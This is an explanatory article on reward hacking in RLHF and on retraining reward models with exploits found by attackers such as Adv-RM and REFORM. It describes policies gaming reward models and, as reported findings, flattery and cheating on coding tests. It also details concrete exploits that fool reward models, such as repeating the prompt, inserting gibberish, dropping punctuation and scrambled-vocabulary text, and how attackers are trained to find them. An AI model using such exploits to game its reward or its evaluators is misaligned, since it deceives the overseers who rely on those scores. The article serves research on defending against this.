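# Retraining reward models on the exploits found against them

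## Reward models, how they are exploited, and the retraining loop

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much a person would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a reward model to train a language model, which researchers call the policy. Human annotators cannot judge every response the policy writes during training, so they judge a sample. The developers fit the reward model to those judgments and use it to score the rest.

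In mathematics and coding, programs that check the answer have largely replaced reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models remain valuable for open-ended work such as clinical counseling and creative writing, where no program can verify quality and no one can fully specify it in written criteria.

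A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and policy training searches for responses that it scores highly. Some of the highest-scoring responses are bad. The obvious remedy is to collect those bad responses, label them as bad, add them to the reward model's training data, retrain the model and repeat the process. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

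Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label on the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer.

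The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the probability that response A beats response B is

σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human's choice. Suppose the human chose the Ramaphosa answer, and the reward model scores it 2 and the Zuma answer 1. The difference is 1, so the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference is one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training changes the scores most on pairs that the model gets wrong.

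The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same loss as 2 and 1. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, states that adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The researchers wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum score, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero. They therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

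### Training the policy under a KL penalty

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its average score. Without a brake, the policy can drift far from the model it started as and collect points from the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the policy π maximizes

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The starting policy π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀, and average this over responses sampled from π. The weight τ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

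In practice, the training code usually subtracts the penalty from each response's reward, using the formula in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). With a weight of 0.1, a response that the policy now writes 20 times as often as the starting policy did loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. If the reward model overrates that response by three points, its score after the penalty is still about 2.7 points too high.

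### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where its true quality starts to fall, even though the reward model's score still rises. Measuring it requires knowing the policy's true quality at many points in many training runs, and that many human labels would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, as the true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and the team trained much smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized policies against the small models and tracked the gold score as optimization proceeded. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold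 model should be larger because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size imitates that.

The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that for reinforcement learning the curve follows

gold score = d (α − β log d).

For best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n responses the reward model scores highest, the curve is d (α − βd), where α determines the early climb and β the later decline. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β moves the peak to a larger d.

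Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the training pairs. The reward model then gives longer answers higher scores, and the policy learns to write answers well past the length that helps. Retraining on exploits should be able to fix such failures, because it supplies the missing data.

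When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like early stopping and did not repair the reward model. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues got a somewhat different result when they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, who typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. A penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization against a single reward model but significantly reduced quality.

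Good results in simulations with a gold model should be discounted somewhat, because the gold model only stands in for human judgment. Human labels can miss what people want, as when annotators rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, and Gao and colleagues point out that gold-model experiments don't include that kind of error. They also suspect that reward models resemble one another, in which case a small one may imitate a large one better than it would imitate a person.

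### What counts as an exploit

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward for a single response. For a Bradley–Terry model this number is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score changes the gap but not the model's preferences. The gap therefore can't show whether a response is overrated. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every response the wrong value but ranks them all correctly, so using it to choose the best of n responses cannot produce a systematic decline in true quality.

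Comparing margins removes the difficulty. Let g(x, y) be true quality and y₀ a reference response to the same prompt, typically one from the starting policy. The overrating of y is

[ r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) ] − [ g(x, y) − g(x, y₀) ].

A response y to a prompt x is overrated when the reward model's margin for it over a reference response y₀, r(x, y) − r(x, y₀), exceeds the true margin, g(x, y) − g(x, y₀). Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels in these differences. An overrated response is an exploit if the reward model also reverses the true order, so that r(x, y) > r(x, y₀) but g(x, y) < g(x, y₀).

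Suppose a reference response has a model score of 1 and a true quality of 1. A response with a model score of 4 and a true quality of 2 is overrated by 2 points but is still better than the reference. A response with the same model score but a true quality of 0 is overrated by 4 points and is an exploit, because it is worse than the reference. Mistaking the response with a true quality of 2 for an exploit, and so labeling it worse than the reference, would teach the reward model a false preference.

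The size of the overrating is meaningful only if r and g share a scale, so Gao and colleagues recentered and rescaled their scores before comparing them. The definition of an exploit uses only the order of the scores and needs no such adjustment. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful if it produces the same reversal of order. They found that two similar responses can pass this test by chance, so in simulations they added a stricter test, which requires the reward model to score the response above the starting policy's average and the gold score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

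*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy that orders policies differently from the true reward can meet this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless. A retraining scheme therefore has to target the exploits that a policy will actually reach in training, rather than every possible exploit.

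### The loop as a game and as a procedure

An attacker is a model or search procedure whose only task is to find exploits. With an attacker a that writes a response for each prompt, the loop approximates this problem:

min over r, max over a, of the average of [ r(x, a(x)) − r(x, y₀) ] − [ g(x, a(x)) − g(x, y₀) ].

The attacker looks for outputs that the reward model overrates as much as possible, and the reward model is trained to minimize this overrating. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up this kind of game for models that score individual reasoning steps. A generator corrupts a correct step, and the reward model has to detect the error.

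A reward model that gave the reference 0 and everything else −100 would solve the formula, because it would overrate nothing, but it would be useless for training. The formula also contains g, which nobody can compute outside a simulation. In practice, therefore, the reward model minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on labeled data, and the original preference pairs stay in the training data to keep it from giving low scores to everything unfamiliar. The procedure has four steps.

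1. Search. The attacker, or the policy itself, produces responses that the current reward model scores highly.
2. Label. A person, a stronger model or a fixed rule decides whether each response is worse than its reference.
3. Add. Each confirmed exploit enters the training data as the losing half of a preference pair.
4. Retrain. The developers fit a new reward model to the enlarged data.

One pass through the four steps is a round. A few pairs like the exploit with a model score of 4 against a reference of 1 might change the reward model considerably. Before retraining, the model gives the correct label a probability of σ(−3), or 0.05, so the loss is 3.05 and its gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.95, compared with 0.27 for the correctly ranked pair from the South African example.

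Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeated retraining should help if the policy covers its total distance d in k equal stretches, each against a fresh reward model. The final gold score rises by β · d · log k, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, so the formula no longer holds if retraining shrinks β or the policy gets better at finding weak spots.

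### Four measures of success

At least four quantities could support a claim that retraining has reduced overoptimization: the number of training steps before true quality starts to decline, the peak quality, the quality at the end of training, and the gap between the reward model's score and true quality at a given KL divergence.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run that shows this kind of exploitation, although its training score came from written grading criteria instead of a learned reward model. On a medical task, gold quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell over the next 360 steps while the training score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts gold quality at about 28% by the end.

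A repair can improve one measure without improving another. For example, it may postpone the decline in quality without raising the peak. This delay is of little use to a developer who can already tell when to stop training, but outside simulations developers commonly can't, because small losses of quality are hard to see, and the delay then helps a lot. Reward hacking is the broader term for gaining score at the expense of the real goal, and Bukharin and colleagues call the time until it begins the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. However, if that time is counted in training steps, it depends on how fast the policy changes. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled the divergence.

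Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, adding a KL penalty widened the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score without changing the gold score. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so comparisons at equal divergence are fair only within one optimization method. Where no gold model exists, researchers use outside benchmarks. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counseling model on the reward model's score alone, its benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the final step, a decline that reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden.

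### Origins, and a warning about data

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described an early version of the idea, which they called "adversarial reward functions". They observed that the learning system is potentially powerful, while the reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the learning system rates highly and a human rates poorly. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second learns to spot them. They said the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent collecting the reward. They did not say how to arrange that, and they ran no experiment.

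Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, came closer to the retraining loop. They had evidence from Atari games that an agent trained against a frozen reward model learns to exploit it, so the predicted score rises while the real game score collapses. They discussed two responses. One was online feedback, in which people keep judging the agent's current behavior and the reward model keeps learning, though they noted that this feedback only reacts to what has already happened. The other was adversarial training, in which separate agents search for weaknesses in the reward model, and the user reviews the failures and adds them to the data. They warned that even if this worked, it might push the need for data "beyond affordable limits".

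Later measurements lend some support to that warning. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not help, but four times as much data helped substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the measurements with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold score followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by a factor of only 1.4 when the data grows 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

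However, their theory assumes that the pairs are picked without knowledge of the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. The retraining loop is a form of adaptive collection. It is practical only if a pair chosen because the reward model gets it wrong improves the model much more than a pair chosen without regard to its errors. There are three views on whether it does and on who should choose the pairs.

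One view is that a trained attacker can find the important exploits and a few rounds of retraining can fix them, as Bukharin and colleagues report for their method, Adv-RM. A second view is that relabeling the policy's own outputs achieves the same result without an attacker. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports gains from this approach that start to level off after three rounds. A third view is that new exploits appear after each retraining. Baldo and colleagues found that retraining a reward model on the behaviors they had discovered did not prevent reward hacking.

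## The case for a trained attacker

An ordinary policy finds exploits only incidentally. When the reward model gives a good response and a bad one the same score, the policy earns the same reward for either, so training doesn't favor the bad one. A trained attacker earns more reward for the bad one. If the attacker finds the serious exploits before policy training begins, developers can retrain the reward model on them first, so the policy never uses them.

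Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology built Adv-RM to test this idea. They posted the paper on April 8, 2025, and revised it on April 11. The last chapter of Bukharin's dissertation, *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment* (April 25, 2025), covers the same approach.

The 2016 proposal for adversarial reward functions relied on people to identify which highly scored outcomes were bad. Bukharin and colleagues considered that too expensive and used a second reward model instead.

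### How the attacker earns its reward

Bukharin and colleagues rescale the scores of the reward model under attack, r₁, and a second reward model, r₂, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two models disagree strongly about a response, at least one of them is wrong, and the response is probably unlike anything in their training data.

The simplest attacker would maximize the disagreement between the two models while keeping r₁'s score above a threshold T(x), the average score that r₁ gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. But two models can disagree about a response that both rate highly. For example, a response that scores 5 on r₁ and 3 on r₂ may simply be very good, despite the 2-point disagreement.

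Bukharin and colleagues therefore give the second model's score a heavy negative weight. The attacker a maximizes

average of r₁(x, a(x)) − λ · r₂(x, a(x)), subject to r₁(x, a(x)) > T(x).

They tried 8, 10 and 12 for the weight λ. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.2 on the target and −0.5 on the second model earns the attacker 1.2 + 5 = 6.2. A good answer that scores 1.5 and 1.4 earns 1.5 − 14 = −12.5, and the response that scores 5 and 3 earns −25. With λ = 1, that last response would have earned 2 and beaten the first, which would have earned 1.7.

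A heavy weight creates a new problem, which the threshold solves. Text that scores −2 on the target and −3 on the second model would earn −2 + 30 = 28, although it fools neither of them. To prevent this, the attacker's actual reward in training has two cases:

- r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x);
- r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The constant C is meant to make failing the threshold worse than passing it. Bukharin and colleagues give its value as −25, but their formula subtracts C, so failing text that scores −2 on the target would earn 23 and the attacker would learn to fail. They presumably meant a penalty of 25 points, which would give that text −27.

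Keeping r₁ in the second case also helps the attacker get started. A response just below the threshold earns slightly more than one far below it, so training pushes the attacker toward the threshold even before any response passes. A penalty of 25 doesn't guarantee that every pass earns more than every failure, since a response that scores 3 on both models earns −27. But such scores are rare on this scale, and the attacker isn't being trained to find responses that score highly on both models.

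### Training the attacker and filtering its output

The attacker begins as a copy of the starting policy, here Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Bukharin and colleagues train it with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt (four in this case) and reinforces those whose reward is higher than the average of the others. They collect the attacker's responses throughout training, so the collection includes exploits from different stages.

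A response stays in the pool only if its target score exceeds T(x) and its value of r₁ − λ · r₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses (a z-score above 1.96). In a normal distribution, about 2.5% of values are that high.

This filter can be much stricter than the attacker's reward. Suppose that both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the starting policy's responses and are positively correlated. With a weight of 10, the standard deviation of r₁ − 10 · r₂ is between 9 and about 10, and the cutoff is between about 18 and 20. The response that earned 6.2 would not pass. With the same 1.2 points on the target, it would need a score of about −1.7 or lower on the second model to pass.

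No person looks at the responses that pass, because the disagreement between the two reward models serves as the label.

### Success in the simulated setting

To check how often the attacker's responses were actually bad, Bukharin and colleagues first ran a simulation with NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model. They used it to relabel HelpSteer2-Preference, a public set of preference pairs, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

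They measured success by the standard test, in which the target and gold models rank responses in opposite orders, and by the stricter test, which requires a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. Bukharin and colleagues describe scores below that cutoff as the bottom 5% of responses, but for a normal distribution they are the bottom 2.5%, since the 5% figure counts both tails.

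On 128 training prompts, Adv-RM passed the standard test 99% of the time and the strict test 93% of the time. On test prompts it passed both every time. The alternatives did far worse:

- TextFooler, an older attack on text classifiers, replaces words with synonyms. It passed the standard test on 10% of training prompts and 19% of test prompts, and never passed the strict one.
- StyleAdv rewrites a response in another style, such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose. It never succeeded.
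- Answers taken from other prompts never succeeded either.
- A policy trained well past its best point passed the standard test about 8% of the time and the strict test 1–3% of the time.

TextFooler and StyleAdv change the wording of a response but keep most of its meaning, so the target and the gold model seldom rank the changed response differently. This was true even though Bukharin and colleagues generated at least 50 TextFooler variants per prompt and kept those with the largest effect on the score. For Adv-RM, they generated only four attacks and kept the one with the highest value of r₁ − λ · r₂.

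They also tested versions of the method that each lacked one part. The full method's strict success rate was 93%, compared with 73% without the filter, 16% without unequal weights and zero without the threshold. The arithmetic above would predict the zero, because without the threshold the attacker gets the most reward by writing text that both models score badly.

### Success against three large reward models

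The two models in the simulation were nearly identical, and their training labels came from the gold model that also judged the attacks. Bukharin and colleagues next attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The second model was now an entirely different reward model, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron for two of the targets and an in-house NVIDIA model for the third, which was that Nemotron.

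Four annotators compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method produced them. The table gives the share of pairs in which they preferred the response that the target scored lower.

| Target | Adv-RM | Over-trained policy | TextFooler | Exploit that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
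| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | Leaving out punctuation |

The standard errors are mostly 5 to 6 points, so the gap between Adv-RM and the other attacks is much too large to be chance, though the differences between the second and third targets could be. Bukharin and colleagues summarize these results as success rates above 80%, but the rate was slightly lower than that for the largest model under human judges, and much lower for one of the targets under language model judges.

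These are crude failures for models of this size and rank. A person would notice a response that merely repeats the question, and an ordinary preference dataset contains few such responses because language models rarely write them. The exploits were also specific to their targets, transferring weakly for the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A fixed list of known bad patterns would therefore miss much of what a search against the particular reward model finds.

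### Why an over-trained policy is a weak attacker

The over-trained policy is the most informative comparison, because the easiest way to look for exploits is to keep training an ordinary policy until it goes wrong. Bukharin and colleagues trained theirs for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, or 150 steps instead of 50 in the simulation and 240 instead of 80 with real data.

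The ordinary policy mostly produced decent responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. In the earlier example, an ordinary policy gets 1.5 for the good answer and 1.2 for the exploit, so it learns to write the good answer. The attacker gets −12.5 and 6.2 for the same two responses, so it learns the exploit. As long as quality still raises the score, a policy can score well by writing good responses with a few flaws.

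Such a policy can still be overoptimizing the reward model. If its quality has fallen from its peak but is still above the starting policy's, few of its responses count as exploits when the reference comes from the starting policy.

This result also raises doubt about whether the attacker is useful, because a reward model may not need protection from repeated prompts if an ordinary policy seldom writes anything that bad. The attacker is useful only if the retrained reward model holds up better when an ordinary policy trains against it, which success rates don't measure.

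### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues pair each attack, as the losing response, with a winning response from the starting policy. They choose a winning response that the target scores above the starting policy's average, to avoid treating a poor response as a good one.

Every such pair is meant to be one that the target gets wrong, but the stated rules allow exceptions. With a threshold of 0, an attack that scores 0.3 and a winning response that scores 0.5 both qualify, even though the target already ranks them correctly. Such pairs do no harm, but the reward model learns less from them.

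Each round adds about 1,000 pairs containing the attacker's exploits to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch with the Bradley–Terry loss. The attacker then searches for weaknesses in the new model. Pairs from earlier rounds stay in the data, so each new model trains on all the exploits found so far. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeds, and the procedure stops.

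Two rounds add only about 2,000 pairs in total, with no human labeling beyond the original dataset. This suggests that adversarial training does not need the impractical amount of data that Leike and colleagues had feared.

In the simulation, policies reached the best final quality with about 1,000 attacks in the training data, and adding more pairs per round lowered it. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacks resemble one another. An attacker that has found an exploit that works tends to repeat it, and after a few hundred responses without punctuation, further ones add little. If overfitting is the reason, more data might help if the attacks were more varied, but they did not test this.

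### Longer policy training, with about the same peak

To test whether the retraining matters for an ordinary policy, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against the retrained reward models. They compared the results with those from a conventional reward model, two ensembles and RRM. One ensemble uses the average score of several models, and the other subtracts the spread between their scores from that average. RRM is a simpler kind of data augmentation that pairs responses to a prompt with random responses to other prompts.

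With real preference data, policies trained under Adv-RM kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as under the conventional reward model. Two large language models and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model judged the responses to 128 held-out prompts. In the simulation, the gold score showed little of the usual decline. Policies often collect undeserved reward by writing longer responses, but here the responses did not grow much longer.

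Bukharin and colleagues report that Adv-RM improved quality at the best checkpoint only slightly, and that its benefit was mostly resistance to reward hacking. It therefore mainly helps developers who cannot tell when to stop training.

Part of the delay could come from the policy changing more slowly, if the retrained reward model gives scores that are closer together. The higher final gold score suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but a comparison at equal KL divergence would be more convincing.

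The retrained model kept its ability to judge ordinary responses, scoring 84.0% on RewardBench against 83.3% for the conventional model. It gained about 3 points on difficult chat comparisons and lost about 1 on easy ones. This suggests it does not resist attacks merely by giving low scores to everything unfamiliar. However, the check is not fully independent, because Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep.

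RRM was a strong competitor, although training under Adv-RM was more stable. Training on RRM's off-topic responses helped even though they had failed completely as attacks, so a response does not have to fool the reward model to be useful as training data. Part of the benefit may come from showing the reward model a wider range of bad text, which would also explain how pairs built from repeated prompts and missing punctuation could restrain a policy whose own faults are milder. Adv-RM's margin over RRM is the evidence for using an attacker. The two methods can be combined.

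The second round of attacks helped policy training, but later rounds added very little. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, one of the models that Adv-RM had fooled, judged that comparison. This is a limited concern because attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so a policy trained against a different reward model would not necessarily exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### What it costs

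Conventional RLHF took 224 hours of computing on NVIDIA A100 processors: 32 to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Adv-RM with two rounds took 672. Most of the 448 extra hours went to training two attackers, each of which took 192 hours, as long as a policy. The other 64 hours went to training two extra reward models. The total leaves out the second reward model, which would add 32 hours if a developer had to train one.

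A threefold increase in compute is modest for 8-billion-parameter models, and Bukharin and colleagues consider it worthwhile. Each round adds more compute, so it helps that the benefit ran out after two. The increase would be harder to justify if the reward model needed new attacks every time the developers changed the policy or the prompts.

### What a failed attack shows

Bukharin and colleagues stop retraining the reward model when their attack stops working, so the method that produced the training data also serves as the test. The test is stronger because the attacker trains again on each new reward model. Its failure shows that a new search of the same kind finds few other exploits, not just that the reward model has memorized the old ones.

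Research on image classifiers gives reason for caution about concluding that few other exploits exist. An attack there searches for a tiny change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that an attack can fail either because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak. To tell the two apart, they keep most of the defended classifier but replace its last layer with one that is certain to make a mistake on some image within the attacker's reach. Then they run the original attack. If it misses the planted mistake, its failure against the real classifier is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

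The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

The same test could be adapted to Adv-RM. A researcher could add three points to the retrained model's score for some pattern known to be bad, leave the second model unchanged and see whether the attacker finds the pattern.

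Research on image classifiers is also somewhat encouraging. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, among defenses without formal guarantees, only adversarial training and its variants had withstood stronger attacks. Adv-RM is a form of adversarial training. But those results concern small changes to a given image, which researchers can define exactly, while an attacker on a reward model may write anything. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of adversarial machine learning, argues that the move to language models has made such problems harder to define and solve, and solutions harder to evaluate.

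Adv-RM's attacker could fail for at least three reasons even if serious exploits remain. First, retraining may make exploits harder to find without removing them. If the new reward model scores most unfamiliar text below the threshold, the attacker rarely sees a success to learn from. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a similar effect in classifiers, where a defense can hide the gradients that an attack follows without reducing the number of harmful inputs. Making exploits harder to find may still help with reward models, because the policy learns by a similar kind of trial and error from the same starting point. An obstacle that stops the attacker may therefore also stop the policy, at least in runs of similar length.

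Both reward models may also make the same mistake. The answer that scored 1.5 and 1.4 was assumed to be good, and it earned the attacker −12.5. If it were a confident falsehood that both models overrate, the attacker would still earn −12.5 and learn to avoid it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) blame it for the flattery and cheating on coding tests that remained when they used Adv-RM as a baseline.

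The third is that the attacker may never write the kind of text that contains the exploits, because it starts as a fluent language model and learns only from what it writes. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning but passed its output through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary before the reward model scored it, so that fluent writing came out as nonsense. They needed no second reward model to judge the result, since a person can see at once that it is worthless.

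The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the successor to RewardBench. Before the attacker was trained, about 1% of its scrambled responses outscored an answer to the same prompt by OpenAI's GPT-5. After training, all 800 did, with an average score of 43.8 against 17.5 for GPT-5. Strings of random tokens never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the attacker had to find particular nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

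A search can easily miss such an exploit. A second version of the attack fed one model's token numbers into another model's vocabulary, and 98% of the resulting responses outscored GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues found that the first 1,792 tokens of these responses scored only about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. A researcher who had cut the responses off at 1,792 tokens would have concluded that the attack did not work.

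Zhang and colleagues did not attack a reward model trained with Adv-RM, so their result does not show that Adv-RM's protection fails. They also trained their attacker without a KL penalty and with a scrambled vocabulary, which no ordinary policy has. A policy that starts out writing fluent text and is penalized for moving away from it may never produce the strings their attacker did. For Adv-RM's purpose, the exploits that matter most are readable responses that a policy could plausibly learn to write. The longer training runs are better evidence about those exploits than the failure of Adv-RM's own attacker after two rounds.

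## Other ways of generating exploits: guided decoding and planted reasoning errors

Adv-RM's attackers take a lot of compute to train, and their attacks resemble one another. Two other methods also search for a reward model's mistakes, but in different ways. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model's scores to choose each word of a response as a language model writes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang) introduces APRM, which trains a generator to plant errors in correct mathematical solutions.

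### Steering a response one token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. REFORM takes the five most probable tokens, adds each in turn to the text so far, and has the reward model score the five unfinished responses. To build an exploit, it looks for the token that maximizes

r(x, text so far + token) + α · log π(token),

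where π is the token's probability and α sets how much fluency counts. Suppose α is 1. A token with probability 0.5 that brings the score to 1 gets 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. A token with probability 0.2 that brings the score to 3 gets 3 − 1.61 = 1.39 and wins. A token with probability 0.001 would lose even if it brought the score to 5, because its total is −1.9. In practice, the code samples among the five tokens, so it does not always take the best one.

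REFORM also steers toward low scores to find good responses that the reward model underrates. Pathmanathan and Huang's formula for this case minimizes r + α · log π, which would favor improbable tokens. They presumably meant a minus sign, since their code favors probable tokens.

One weakness of this search is that the reward model was trained only on complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such training can leave the scores of unfinished responses arbitrary. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that using these scores is theoretically imperfect and rely on earlier evidence that it works in practice. Poor guidance should mostly waste effort, because the method calls for checking each finished response before adding it to the training data.

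### Keeping good responses good and bad responses bad

A high score from the reward model is a mistake only if the response is bad. REFORM gets its bad responses from a language model trained on the preference data with the labels swapped, so that it learns to write what people rejected. Its good responses come from a model trained on the original labels. REFORM labels each response by which model wrote it, and no person checks the label. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate the responses and found that, on average, the good ones were still good and the bad ones still bad.

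REFORM checks each finished response against the original preference pair. A new bad response counts if it outscores the pair's good response, and a new good response counts if it scores below the pair's bad one. In one example, a user asks how to steal personal data. The better of the two original answers scored 3.4, while REFORM's answer, full of misspellings and invented terms, scored 6.0. In another, a rambling, misspelled refusal to suggest a shampoo prank scored −3.6, while an answer that proposed cat litter scored 0.7. Labeling that refusal as the good response is debatable, since a question about a prank hardly calls for one.

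Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random rewriting and with a method that asks a language model to change particular attributes of a response. REFORM was clearly better at finding underrated good responses, but the simpler methods did about as well at finding overrated bad responses, and only the overrated bad ones are exploits. When REFORM considered ten or more tokens at each position instead of five, it found more exploits but the text was less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept five.

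### Retraining on a small share of new data

Pathmanathan and Huang generate new responses for only 5% of the training pairs. They choose the pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence, because their earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The model has little left to learn from these pairs, but it can learn from new versions that it ranks wrongly.

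Each selected pair gives two new ones, so the data grows by 10%. Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset went from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset, from 73,907 to 81,297. These are the totals we would expect if the check rejected nothing, but Pathmanathan and Huang say that their search for bad responses sometimes fails. Either they repeated the search until it succeeded, or the reward model already ranked some of the added pairs correctly. RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts, used eight times the original data.

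They then retrained the reward model, which was based on the language model Mistral 7B, from scratch. To test it, they had another language model alter the good response in each test pair by padding it, or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling its harmful words. On average, all of these changes except capitalization reduced the REFORM model's accuracy less than that of an ordinary reward model or one trained with RRM. The test measures whether an altered good response still scores higher than a bad one, so it mainly detects underrating of good responses. A reward model could pass it and still overrate bad responses.

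Retraining reduced accuracy on unaltered pairs only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. These drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs out of 512 and could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang also tried fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, which took less compute, but accuracy dropped to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. This supports keeping the original preference data in every round.

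They also used the retrained model to improve policies in three ways:

- best-of-16 sampling;
- PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm;
- DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, labeled in this case by the reward model.

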